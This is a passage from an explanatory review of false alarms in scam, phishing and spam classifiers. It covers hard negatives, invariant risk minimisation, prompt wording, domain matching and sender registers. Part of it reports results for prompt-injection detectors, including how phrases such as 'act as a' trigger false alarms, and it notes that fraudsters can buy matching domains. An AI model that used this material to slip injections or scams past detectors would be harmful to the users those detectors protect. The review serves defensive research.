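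The experiment has limits that matter for scams. AgentDojo reuses the same attacker accounts, so the probes may have learned to recognise an account number in familiar applications. The clean twins are also easier to judge than a genuine delivery notice, because a careful reader can see that nothing is wrong with the bill.

### Look-alikes from somewhere else

Kale and Vishwanath took their look-alikes for both training and testing from one pool of 80 sentences in one template. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested the effect of using harmless texts from elsewhere. They fine-tuned two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, to detect prompt injections, and then retrained them with 419 hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that use the vocabulary of security and attacks.

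They tested the models on 600 look-alikes written for the purpose and on 872 harmless prompts from three public collections. They had picked the public prompts by subject, such as security or system prompts, and not because any detector had flagged them. The rates are averages over five training runs:

| Model | Written look-alikes: before → after | Public prompts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
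| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

The hard negatives almost eliminated false alarms on the written look-alikes, which they closely resembled. If Shire and Kim had tested only on their own look-alikes, they would have concluded that the problem was solved. But on the public prompts, DeBERTa didn't improve at all, and DistilBERT's improvement was too inconsistent across the five runs to be reliable. Varying the number of hard negatives between 100 and 419 made no clear difference either.

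Instruction-like phrasing seems to explain some of the remaining false alarms. Before training on the hard negatives, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that contained phrases such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 24.7% of the others. In one training run, it also gave 32.1% of all the harmless test prompts a score of at least 0.9, so a modest change in the threshold would have corrected few of these errors.

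*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* reports a similar problem with thresholds. When its researchers raised one detector's threshold until it flagged about 5% of harmless prompts with trigger words, the detector caught 36.9% of the attacks in another dataset. That figure is low partly because the detector was already weak on these unfamiliar attacks.

Shire and Kim's result shows that training on invented look-alikes can fail to prepare a classifier for real ones. A developer who asks a language model to write 500 "genuine" bank alerts would run the same risk, and could detect the problem only by testing on alerts that banks have sent. Shire and Kim did not try adding hard negatives from the public collections, which might have worked much better.

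### Harmless twins on a large scale

*HaloGuard 1.0*, from the company Astroware AI, applies matched negatives to a much wider range of subjects. The filter labels a user's request to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Its developers began with written policies divided into 2,940 narrow topics and had language models generate most of the training data from them.

Each harmful topic has a harmless twin with the same subject and vocabulary but a different purpose. For instance, a request for help with arson and a question about investigating a fire can both contain "accelerant" and "pour pattern". The twin's purpose comes from a fixed list of nine, including law, history, journalism and crime detection. The source data has 155,769 harmless twins. The final dataset has about 1.26 million examples, 35% of them harmful.

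The developers also wrapped requests in forms that attackers often use, such as role-play, a claim of authority, a code block or an encoding that disguises the words. They applied the same wrappers to the harmful and the harmless request in each pair. If half the requests inside a code block are harmless, the code block is no longer a sign of harm.

For an early version of the filter, the developers translated only the harmful requests into other languages. The filter learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated the harmless look-alikes as well.

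The smaller of the two released models, with 0.8 billion parameters, has a false-positive rate of 4.3% across seven safety benchmarks. For the larger, with 4 billion, *HaloGuard 1.0* gives 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another. The developers reviewed a sample of the errors and judged 97% of the false positives to be real mistakes by the filter, not faults in the benchmarks' labels.

A test in other languages produced far more false alarms:

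| Language group | False-positive rate, 0.8B model | False-positive rate, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| European languages | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% |

The averages published with these figures match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark by other researchers. If the figures come from that benchmark, "Indic" means only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" only Thai. Chinese, Japanese and Korean do about as well as English on the same test, which suggests that the translated twins largely removed the link between script and danger for those languages. They clearly did not for Hindi and Thai. The developers blame the low share of harmful examples in the Indic and Southeast Asian training data, but by their own count the share is even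 lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

The rise from 4.3% to 22.1% in English alone fits Shire and Kim's finding that the source of the harmless texts matters. It is unclear how much the twins contributed, because the published comparisons are with other companies' filters, which also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their data.

### Methods that change the objective

Matched negatives take effort to write or collect. Other methods keep the existing examples and change the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which can be low even when the model performs poorly on a small group of messages. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, a classifier that flagged everything with urgency and a link had a false-positive rate of 4.9% overall but 60% on bank alerts.

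Group-robust training targets the worst group instead of the average. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, describe two versions. Group DRO, from 2020, minimises the largest of the groups' losses:

*min over f of max over g of R_g(f)*

Here *f* is the classifier and *R_g(f)* is its average loss on group *g*. Someone has to label the groups first, for example by marking which messages are bank alerts. "Just train twice", from 2021, avoids this labelling by training a classifier, giving extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and training again. Bank alerts that the first classifier flagged would count for more the second time, but so would any scams mislabelled as legitimate.

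Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to use relationships between text and label that are the same in every source of data, and to discard those that vary. If links in messages are strong evidence of a scam in one collection and weak evidence in another, ordinary training pools the two and learns an average. IRM instead treats links as unreliable evidence because their strength differs between the collections.

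The practical version of IRM minimises

*Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]*

Here *e* is a source, *Φ* is the function that turns a text into a score, and *Rᵉ* is the average loss on that source. The number *w* multiplies every score and is fixed at 1. The derivative measures whether the loss on one source would fall if all the scores were slightly larger or smaller. If the scores are the right size for every source, the derivatives are zero and there is no penalty. The constant *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

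A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a word points to the correct label 70% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. Pooling the sources gives 80%, so a classifier that uses only this word would learn a score of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of that label. The score is too large for the first source and too small for the second:

| | Ignore the word | Use the word at 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
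| Loss, both sources together | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Penalty with λ = 100 | 0 | 3.84 |
| Total | 1.39 | 4.84 |

Ordinary training would use the word because it lowers the loss from 1.39 to 1.00, but IRM would give it almost no weight. If a word were right 80% of the time in both sources, the penalty at that score would be zero, so IRM would keep it.

### How well invariant risk minimisation works

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created shortcuts in three ways, the simplest of which was to insert an irrelevant word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each text. The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one training source, 90% in the other, and never in the final test.

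When the test reversed the shortcut, IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training across all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The largest gain was on film descriptions with inserted words, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On data that resembled the training data, where the shortcut still worked, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate. These tests exaggerate the benefit for most practical uses, since real shortcuts seldom reverse completely. For example, urgency is a weaker sign of a scam because real bank alerts are also urgent, but it doesn't become a sign that a message is legitimate.

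Two further tests used more natural shortcuts. In the first, the task was to identify people's professions from short biographies. Gender was a strong clue in the training data but misleading in the test data. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

The other test used film reviews in which one actor's name usually appeared with praise and another's with criticism. A light penalty (λ = 10) reduced the accuracy lost to a misleading name from 18.6 to 14.6 points and left overall accuracy about the same. A heavy penalty (λ = 100) cut the average loss to 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. That average is low partly because the heavy penalty overcorrected on positive reviews, where a misleading name raised accuracy by 5.1 points. On negative reviews, a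 misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points.

IRM needs the link between the shortcut and the label to vary across sources, so it can't help if every collection of legitimate texts lacks bank alerts. Grunenwald and colleagues report that earlier results on language tasks were mixed, and better where researchers had designed the sources to differ in a known shortcut. In their own experiments, they trained only a single layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, so their results don't show how IRM would perform when a developer fine-tunes a whole language model.

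IRM can also reject a good clue if the share of scams differs between sources. If a request for a passcode is four times as common in scams as in legitimate messages in every source, a message with that request has an 80% chance of being a scam in a collection that is half scams, but a 3.9% chance in one with 1% scams. No single score is right for both collections, so the penalty discourages the classifier from using the clue, even though it is four times as common in scams in both. This is a particular problem for scam detection because messages that people report as suspicious contain many scams, while a bank's own outgoing texts contain none. A developer would have to rebalance the sources first, as Grunenwald and colleagues did with their data.

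### What researchers have tried on scam messages

None of the experiments on matched negatives, hard negatives or IRM described above used scam messages. Kale and Vishwanath worked with simulated agents, Shire and Kim with prompts, and Grunenwald and colleagues with reviews, news, film descriptions and biographies. HaloGuard's policies cover fraud, but the filter classifies users' requests to a chatbot and doesn't check whether incoming messages are scams.

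Scam research has mostly used look-alikes for testing rather than training, as Xu and colleagues did with their legitimate housing conversations. The closest training experiment with text messages is still by Reaves and colleagues, but their classifier was built to detect spam rather than fraud, and it was not a language model.

Ordinary fine-tuning may also reduce false alarms without deliberately added look-alikes, as the Korean results in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* suggest. *ReCAST* (2026) offers evidence from real Chinese text messages. Its model learns both to recover wording that senders have disguised to evade filters and to classify messages as harmless, fraud, gambling or pornography. It flagged 7 of 250 harmless messages (2.8%), while a prompt-based classifier flagged 40 (16.0%). With so few messages, the model's true false-alarm rate could be from about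 1% to 6%. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference came from learning to undo disguises and how much from training on labelled messages. Most of the remaining false alarms were legitimate transactional texts that looked risky, which is the kind of message that matched negatives would add to the training data.

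## Can a better prompt reduce the false alarms?

Training on matched negatives requires labelled examples and a model that the developer can retrain. Someone who uses a commercial model without retraining it can change only the prompt. The simplest prompt is a one-line question, like the one Lu and colleagues used. A developer can also list warning signs, ask the model what the sender wants and who would benefit, include example messages with their correct labels, or tell the model to reason before it answers.

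### Two prompts for the same bank alert

Suppose a developer wants a model to judge Marlow Bank's genuine alert about the stopped £412.60 payment. One possible prompt lists warning signs:

> Scams often contain account warnings, urgent language, links and phone numbers. Is this message a scam? Answer "scam", "legitimate" or "can't tell".

Another asks about intent:

> What does the sender want the recipient to do? Who would gain and who would lose if the recipient did it? Then answer "scam", "legitimate" or "can't tell".

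| | Warning-signs prompt | Intent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should weigh | Whether the signs are present | What would follow from tapping the link or calling |
| What it finds in the alert | All four signs | The customer gains if the bank sent it, and a thief gains if not |
| Answer, if it follows the prompt literally | Scam | Can't tell |

"Can't tell" is the best answer from the text alone, and the fraudster's copy would get the same answer. The intent prompt should do better on the two texts from Pellow Parcels. Both have a deadline and a link, but only a thief would benefit from asking for the customer's card number and PIN.

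### Warning signs, or the case for each side

Topcuoglu and colleagues compared several prompts in their July 2026 study of nine older models. Besides the bare instruction and the list of twelve warning signs, they tried a reasoning prompt. With this prompt, the model had to write the best argument that the text was a scam and the best one that it was legitimate, and to answer "uncertain" if the two were about equally convincing.

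The table gives the range of possible false-positive rates, calculated as before from the published precision and recall, with recall on scams in brackets:

| Model | Bare instruction | Warning signs | Argue both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93–94% (99%) | 23–35% (82%) | 49–57% (92%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24–40% (92%) | 6–30% (87%) | 0–23% (82%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 24–29% (83%) | 20–36% (92%) | 4–6% (64%) |
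| GPT-4o | 20–28% (88%) | 15–24% (89%) | 15–16% (84%) |

The list of warning signs removed most of Llama 3 8B's false alarms, but the model also missed more scams. The list may not have removed any of GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms, because most of the additional messages this model correctly labelled clean had previously been labelled uncertain rather than scams.

A prompt that told the model to argue both sides cut GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms to 4–6%, mainly because the model answered "uncertain" for more than three quarters of the legitimate messages. It also caught fewer scams. GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms with this prompt too, but the share of legitimate messages it classified as clean fell from 33% to 14%. A product that warned users about uncertain messages would not have benefited from this change.

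A fourth prompt included safety ratings for the links in a message and told the model to answer "scam" if any link was unsafe. Recall fell from 83% to 11% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 88% to 49% for GPT-4o, probably because the models took the absence of an unsafe link as a sign that the message was legitimate.

Worked examples narrowly gave the best overall accuracy in the study. Llama 3.1 70B classified 65.3% of the messages correctly with ten randomly chosen examples and 61.0% with the bare instruction. Fine-tuning did not clearly beat prompting for small models. Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.3% after training on 1,200 labelled messages and 57.4% with the list of warning signs and no training, although the fine-tuned version was tested on a smaller set of 300 messages. The fine-tuned BERT described earlier did slightly worse than Llama 3.1 70B on the researchers' own messages and much worse on a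 company's.

### Asking what the sender wants

*LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) added descriptions of intent to a basic prompt, explaining that a phishing email may be meant to get the recipient to download something, click a link, or continue through another channel such as the phone. Accuracy on 100 emails fell from 97% to 93% for GPT-4o-mini and from 96% to 95% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and rose from 90% to 91% for Phi-4.

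These differences amount to between one and four emails, and accuracy doesn't separate false alarms from missed phishing. The legitimate emails also came from Enron, so few of them probably resembled a bank alert. More importantly, the descriptions cover what the sender wants the reader to do but not who would benefit, and Marlow Bank also wants the customer to click a link in its genuine alert.

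Research at Northeastern University comes closer to a test of intent. It began as an attempt to find reliable prompts for consumers who receive a suspicious message. Chadalavada, Huang and Staddon (2024) labelled 150 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, and repeatedly revised a prompt in response to the models' errors. In *Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge*, Chai, Sun and Staddon (2026) tested whether a definition helps a model recognise impostor scams, in which someone exploits the victim's trust by impersonating a bank, a relative or another familiar party.

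The test used 1,357 complaints, 187 of which described impostor scams. The prompt contained either no definition of an impostor scam or an explanation published by one of six organisations, including the CFPB and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US banks. The table shows the approximate share of other complaints that each model wrongly labelled as impostor scams, with recall in brackets. I calculated these shares from the precision and recall in the first of two runs.

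| Model | No definition | CFPB text | OCC text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 10% (94%) | 7% (88%) | 9% (93%) |
| GPT 5.2 | 14% (96%) | 1% (75%) | 9% (93%) |
| GPT 5.5 | 3% (90%) | 4% (94%) | 4% (95%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% (91%) | 4% (84%) | 11% (98%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% (92%) | 2% (86%) | 5% (94%) |

The CFPB text nearly eliminated GPT 5.2's false positives, but the model then missed a quarter of the impostor scams. The OCC text almost doubled Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well without a definition, and Chai and colleagues interpret the models' stable answers as a sign that they had already learned the concept. But GPT 5.5's precision with the CFPB text was 0.81 in one run and 0.94 in the other.

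*Prompt Engineering for Imposter Scam Detection by Resourced-Constrained Organizations*, an earlier abstract by the same researchers, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare prompts containing definitions with prompts containing worked examples. The best prompt with definitions had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.96, while the best prompt with examples had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 1.0. The test set had only about 56 impostor scams, so the first prompt produced roughly 4 false positives and the second roughly 11.

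These figures don't measure how often a model flags legitimate messages. The complaints are people's accounts of what happened to them, and many of the "negatives" describe other kinds of fraud. A complaint often reveals that the caller was an impostor and that the money is gone, which a bank alert can't do. The results show that a definition can help a model apply a concept when the text contains the relevant facts.

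### Examples and reasoning in text-message filters

Salman, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *SpaLLM-Guard*, tested prompts on real text messages. Their task was to detect spam, which includes advertising as well as fraud. The main test set had 5,000 spam and 5,000 harmless messages. The table gives false-positive rates, with recall in brackets:

| Model | No examples | Ten spam examples | Five chosen examples | Reasoning | Fine-tuned |
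|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.2% (86%) | 0.1% (75%) | 0.1% (88%) | 0.9% (96%) | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.8% (85%) | 0.5% (67%) | 0.9% (91%) | 3.5% (90%) | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16.8% (92%) | 45.1% (95%) | 12.9% (88%) | 17.3% (95%) | 1.0% (98%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.6% (98%) | 31.8% (91%) | 10.0% (88%) | 27.7% (92%) | 0.04% (90%) |
| Mistral 7B | 36.6% (97%) | 93.9% (100%) | 52.7% (99%) | 34.7% (77%) | – |

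The ten examples were all spam. With them, Mistral 7B, a small model, labelled nearly everything spam, perhaps because the prompt showed no harmless messages. The five chosen examples included one harmless message and worked better for most models. But Salman and colleagues picked them after studying each model's errors and kept trying new ones until accuracy stopped rising, so these results are probably optimistic. They also describe this test as having 200 harmless messages, which can't produce a rate of 0.1% because one message is 0.5% of 200.

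Fine-tuned Mixtral had the best balance of errors. But its training and test messages came from a random split of one collection, so any shortcuts it learned in training would also have worked on the test messages. In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned Mixtral on an older collection and tested it on spam from 2020 to 2023. Recall was 81%, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Adding five recent spam examples to the prompt raised recall to 93% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%.

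Salman and colleagues also examined the errors the models made when given no examples. They attribute many of Llama 2 70B's false alarms to the words "offer", "win", "prize", "free" and "account", along with links, phone numbers and urgency. For Mixtral, they name "transaction" and "confirmation". Llama 2 70B also flagged "YES! We should all have dinner! I miss you dearly!", which they attribute to its enthusiastic tone. These are the researchers' interpretations. Unlike Li and colleagues, who studied prompt guards, they did not delete the words to see whether the answers changed.

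Examples from the recipient's own inbox may be more useful than general ones. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar, 2026) gave models a few of the user's past legitimate emails together with reputation data on domains and links, and Llama 4 Scout's false positives fell by 66.7%. Because the reputation data changed at the same time, the drop can't be attributed to the examples alone.

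Reasoning made little difference to GPT-4 once it had good examples. With medium-length examples and no reasoning instructions, its false-positive rate was 0.8% and its recall 95%, almost the same as with reasoning. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested reasoning on two related tasks, detecting unsafe text and invented facts. Reasoning generally improved how well models ranked texts overall, but models without it caught more of the bad cases when the false-positive rate had to stay below 1%. In one example, a model became steadily more confident that a safe text was unsafe as it reasoned. Such confident errors force developers to set a higher threshold, which misses more real cases. A filter for a bank that sends a million alerts a month would need a false-positive rate below 1%.

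### Ten prompts on the same 2,000 emails

The largest comparison of prompts is Ron Litvak's *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, from March 2026. A system prompt is the standing instruction a developer gives a model before it sees any messages. Litvak tested 10 system prompts on 11 models with 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, all synthetic. For each email, the model decided whether to follow the link or block it, for 220,000 decisions in total.

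The phishing emails contained real malicious links. The legitimate ones covered routine matters such as receipts, shared files, meetings and deliveries. Litvak's rules for generating them excluded urgent language and requests for verification or passwords. Almost all of these legitimate emails greeted the recipient personally and mentioned earlier contact.

Six of the prompts gave the model a general attitude or task. These are the averages across the 11 models:

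| Prompt | Phishing blocked | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first: err on the side of caution | 93% | 57% |
| Balanced: tell safe links from phishing | 70% | 30% |
| Trust context: colleagues routinely share documents | 63% | 32% |
| Helpful: avoid blocking legitimate requests | 60% | 36% |
| Minimal: should the user click? | 57% | 23% |
| Efficiency first: avoid unnecessary delays | 45% | 26% |

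The security-first prompt worked much like a lower threshold. Models caught more phishing but also blocked more than half of the legitimate emails. Those emails contained no urgency or password requests, so these features can't explain the false alarms. A genuine fraud alert, which looks more like a scam, might be blocked even more often. Reassuring instructions didn't reliably help either. The "helpful" prompt instructed models not to block legitimate requests, but they blocked more of them than they did with the minimal prompt.

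Litvak then wrote three prompts instructing the model to compare the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @) with the domain in the link. A fourth prompt kept this rule but let the model block an email with matching domains if something else looked suspicious. The table shows the share of legitimate email blocked, with recall in brackets. The middle column uses whichever of the three domain-matching prompts scored best for that model on the same emails, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

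| Model | Six general prompts, average | Best domain-matching prompt | Matching with permission to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.2% (95%) | 7.1% (91%) | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% (97%) | 4.6% (90%) | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.7% (95%) | 2.0% (93%) | 36.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32.8% (57%) | 43.3% (97%) | 38.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 32.1% (55%) | 1.9% (86%) | 7.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 25.0% (72%) | 5.0% (97%) | 15.9% |
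| DeepSeek v3.2 | 24.6% (44%) | 25.1% (91%) | 79.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 19.2% (46%) | 2.6% (85%) | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.1% (33%) | 3.8% (94%) | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% (62%) | 7.6% (96%) | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.8% (58%) | 0.6% (82%) | 2.8% |

Domain matching reduced false alarms for nine of the 11 models, often by a large margin. Litvak emphasises that it also lowered recall for models that were already catching most of the phishing. With the simplest matching prompt, Claude Haiku's recall fell from 94.6% to 75.4%, but its false-positive rate fell from 81.2% to 2.6%, so it became far better at telling phishing from legitimate messages among these emails.

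### Why domain matching looked so good

In Litvak's test set, 98.4% of the legitimate emails linked to the sender's own domain. Only 73 of the 1,000 phishing emails are described as doing the same. If all the others had mismatched domains, a short program that blocked every mismatch, without reading the email, would catch 92.7% of the phishing and block 1.6% of the legitimate email. GPT-5.2's best result was similar, catching 93.4% of the phishing and blocking 2.0% of the legitimate email.

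Honest email often links to other domains. A colleague shares a Google document, or an invitation leads to Zoom. The test set had only 16 such emails, and with the simplest matching prompt the models blocked 54.0% of them on average, compared with 7.4% of the legitimate emails whose domains matched. Litvak therefore generated another 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains and tried them on two models:

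| Model | Original legitimate emails blocked | Legitimate emails with mismatched domains blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 72% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.1% | 89% |

If a fifth of a company's legitimate email linked to other domains, GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate would be about 17% (0.8 × 3.8% + 0.2 × 72%).

The rule also led models to miss phishing emails. A fraudster can register a domain for about $10 and use it for both the sender's address and the link. On the 73 phishing emails of this kind, average recall with the simplest matching prompt was 43.1%, against 84.6% on the rest. With the minimal prompt, which doesn't mention domains, recall on the same 73 was 81.2%. So the models could find reasons to suspect these emails, but the matching prompt led them to give those reasons less weight. Grok noticed a strange link path in one and wrote that it "does not override domain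 consistency", although its instructions were to rely on the match "primarily", not exclusively.

Letting the models override the rule restored much of the lost recall, but it also brought back the false alarms for several of them. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini blocked 8.2% of the legitimate emails and DeepSeek blocked 79.9%, so a developer can't assume that a prompt tuned on one model will suit another.

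The matching prompts thus made the models rely less on general suspicion and more on another visible cue, one that honest senders often lack and fraudsters can buy. The link ratings in the study by Topcuoglu and colleagues seem to have had a similar effect. Asking a model who benefits might direct it to intent instead, but none of these experiments tested that question on genuine bank alerts. Even a model that answered it perfectly would need information about whether the link in Marlow Bank's text belongs to the bank, and Litvak concludes that such facts probably have to come from outside the prompt.

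## When is the text alone not enough, and what does checking the sender add?

A classifier can flag an honest message for two reasons, and training can correct only one of them. The two texts from Pellow Parcels ask for different things, so a classifier that flags the genuine one has missed a difference in the wording, which better training or a better prompt might fix. But a fraudster can copy Marlow Bank's alert word for word and change only where the link leads, and then the wording can't show which alert is genuine.

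### The limit on text-only classification

Suppose Marlow Bank sends an alert to 990 customers in one month, and fraudsters send the same words to 10. A classifier given only the words has to treat all 1,000 texts alike.

| | Genuine alerts flagged | Scams missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Flag none | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Flagging none is the better choice here, and it leaves 10 errors, or 1% of the texts. If the fraudsters sent 3,000 copies, flagging all would be better, and it would leave 990 errors in 3,990 texts, or 25%. The smallest possible number of errors is always the smaller of the two counts. Adding this up over every distinct text *x* gives the lowest error rate that any text-only classifier can reach, which statisticians call the Bayes error:

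*Σₓ min[ P(x, scam), P(x, legitimate) ]*

Here *P(x, scam)* is the share of all messages that are scams with the text *x*, and *P(x, legitimate)* is the share that are legitimate messages with that text. A text that only scammers send, or only legitimate senders send, adds nothing to the sum.

When scams and genuine alerts have identical text, labelling them at random doesn't separate them. A classifier that randomly flags 30% of these messages will catch about 30% of the scams and wrongly flag about 30% of the genuine alerts.

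Checking the sender can work better than reading the text alone. Suppose 95% of the fraudsters' copies fail the check, along with 2% of the genuine alerts. In the first month, flagging every failure would catch nine or ten of the 10 scams and raise about 20 false alarms. Catching as many scams from the text alone would raise about 940. Even with the check, about two-thirds of the warnings would be wrong, because genuine alerts are so much more common than copies. A check that honest senders often fail is therefore not much use, even if it catches every fraudster.

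Some classifiers have only part of the message. According to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026), the text of a phishing email may give little context while an image, PDF or calendar invitation contains the rest.

### What can break the tie

Several kinds of information could separate Marlow Bank's alert from the copy, and honest senders can fail every one of these checks:

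| Information | What it can show | How an honest sender can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | Whether someone forged the address | The company has set up its mail servers wrongly |
| Directory of official senders | Whether the address or name belongs to the organisation | A contractor sends the message, or the company never registered |
| Link destination | Whether the link leads to the organisation's own site | The document or survey is on another company's site |
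| Contact history | Whether the recipient has dealt with this sender before | A daughter writes from a new phone |
| Earlier messages | Where the conversation is heading | A stranger texts a wrong number and keeps chatting |
| Confirmation through another channel | Whether the bank or relative really sent it | Nobody answers the phone |

Email has three standard authentication methods. SPF lets a receiving server check that a domain has authorised the server that sent the email. DKIM adds a signature that shows whether anyone has altered the email on the way. DMARC combines the two and lets the owner of a domain set a policy for emails that fail.

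Passing these checks proves only that the address is real. A fraudster can register a domain, set up all three methods and pass. *PiMRef* estimates that attackers forged the sender's address in 10% of the emails in PhishPot, a public phishing collection, and used their own accounts or domains in the other 90%.

*A Gmail-Based Phishing Detection Prototype for Nigerian Fintech Emails Using Sender Checks* (2026) describes a system that compares the displayed address with a list of known financial companies, but notes that a familiar address doesn't prove where an email came from. A directory like this shows whose address it is, so it works best combined with authentication, which shows that the address is genuine.

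### Registers of text-message senders

Businesses and fraudsters can both choose the name that appears at the top of their text messages. Ireland and Australia now keep registers of these names, and their experience shows what happens when honest senders fail a check.

Since 3 July 2025, Irish phone companies have replaced unregistered sender names on text messages with "Likely Scam". The Journal's *What's going wrong with ComReg's new scam-text warning system?* (2025) reported within days that genuine texts from hospitals, the bank AIB and the health insurer VHI had received the label. Some of the senders had registered, and the regulator blamed technical faults at the companies that carry the messages. Because the label replaced the sender's name, customers couldn't tell who had written to them.

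The regulator, ComReg, had planned to block unregistered names from October 2025 but postponed this because of the faults. By 20 August 2026 the register had 21,569 names, and ComReg still warned on its website that "Likely Scam" texts might come from honest businesses, including registered ones.

Australia uses a milder label than "Likely Scam". Under rules announced in ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026), phone companies have marked texts from unregistered names "Unverified" since 1 July 2026. ACMA, the communications regulator, says such a text may be a scam or may come from a business that hasn't registered yet. "Unverified" describes the evidence more fairly, because a missing registration doesn't show the sender's intent. But the label may not help honest senders much. Phones group all unverified texts, including scams, into one thread,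 and ACMA (2026) warned businesses in an earlier notice that wary customers might ignore or delete these texts.

### Does extra information reduce false alarms on email?

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* tested two models on the same 23,100 emails, first with only the subject and body, then also with the sender, links and attachment names. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 398 legitimate emails as phishing without the extra information and 215 with it. If about a third of the emails were legitimate, its false-positive rate fell from about 5% to 3%. It also called fewer phishing emails legitimate, 13 instead of 33, so the improvement didn't come from a higher threshold for labelling an email as phishing. Qwen 2.5 72B had little room to reduce false alarms because it started with only 29, but the number of phishing emails it called legitimate fell from 1,190 to 882.

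These gains are probably larger than they would be on real email. Language models wrote 19,800 of the emails and filled in many of the missing links and file names. Their instructions allowed only deceptive or invented domains in the phishing emails, but allowed official domains in the legitimate ones. The test includes almost no emails from honest companies that send mail through contractors.

The evidence for contact history is weaker. Al Barwani and colleagues reported the drop in Llama 4 Scout's false alarms, from 12% to 4%, on a dataset with only 250 legitimate emails. Those emails and the past emails given to the model as examples came from users' mailboxes, while the phishing emails came from public repositories and security feeds. An email's resemblance to the examples could therefore have shown where it came from as well as whether it was legitimate.

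### Reading the headers

In *ChatSpamDetector*, an early system, Koide, Fukushi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check the sender by giving it each email's headers as well as its body. Headers are the technical lines that record the sender, the route and often the results of authentication. The prompt told the model to look for impersonated brands, signs of a forged sender, manipulative wording and misleading links.

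GPT-4 flagged 3 of 1,000 legitimate emails and caught 1,007 of 1,010 phishing emails. One false alarm was an email from the supermarket Tesco, sent from a domain other than the one GPT-4 associated with Tesco. Another was a promotion with the words "GET YOUR FREE NECKLACE NOW". GPT-3.5, with the same headers and prompt, flagged 32 legitimate emails, some because of words like "free" and "discount". It misclassified one email from a person's Hotmail address as an impersonation of Hotmail.

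Koide and colleagues didn't run the models without the headers, so the result doesn't show how much the headers helped. ChatSpamDetector also did worse in a later test. *PiMRef* ran it with GPT-4 on 2,103 legitimate emails from the same public collection, and it flagged 208 (9.9%). This is possibly because Koide and colleagues had left out emails whose sender address had been replaced with a dummy domain such as example.com. A dummy address would look like a forged one, and *PiMRef* doesn't mention leaving these emails out. The version of GPT-4 may also have changed.

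### Checking the claimed identity against a list

*PiMRef*, presented in November 2026, checks the sender's email domain instead of relying on a general model to judge identity. A small language model marks the phrases in an email that state who the sender is and what the recipient should do. A second model matches the claimed identity to a list of 3,650 organisations and their official email domains. For a claim such as "Dear colleague", the system compares the sender's domain with the recipient's. It raises an alarm only if the domain is wrong and the email asks for action.

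| System | Legitimate emails | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatSpamDetector, original test | 1,000 | 3 (0.3%) |
| ChatSpamDetector, later test | 2,103 | 208 (9.9%) |
| PiMRef, same emails as the later test | 2,103 | 25 (1.2%) |
| PiMRef, seven older public collections | 90,155 | 250 (0.28%) |
| PiMRef, three researchers' inboxes | about 9,276 | about 10 (0.1%) |

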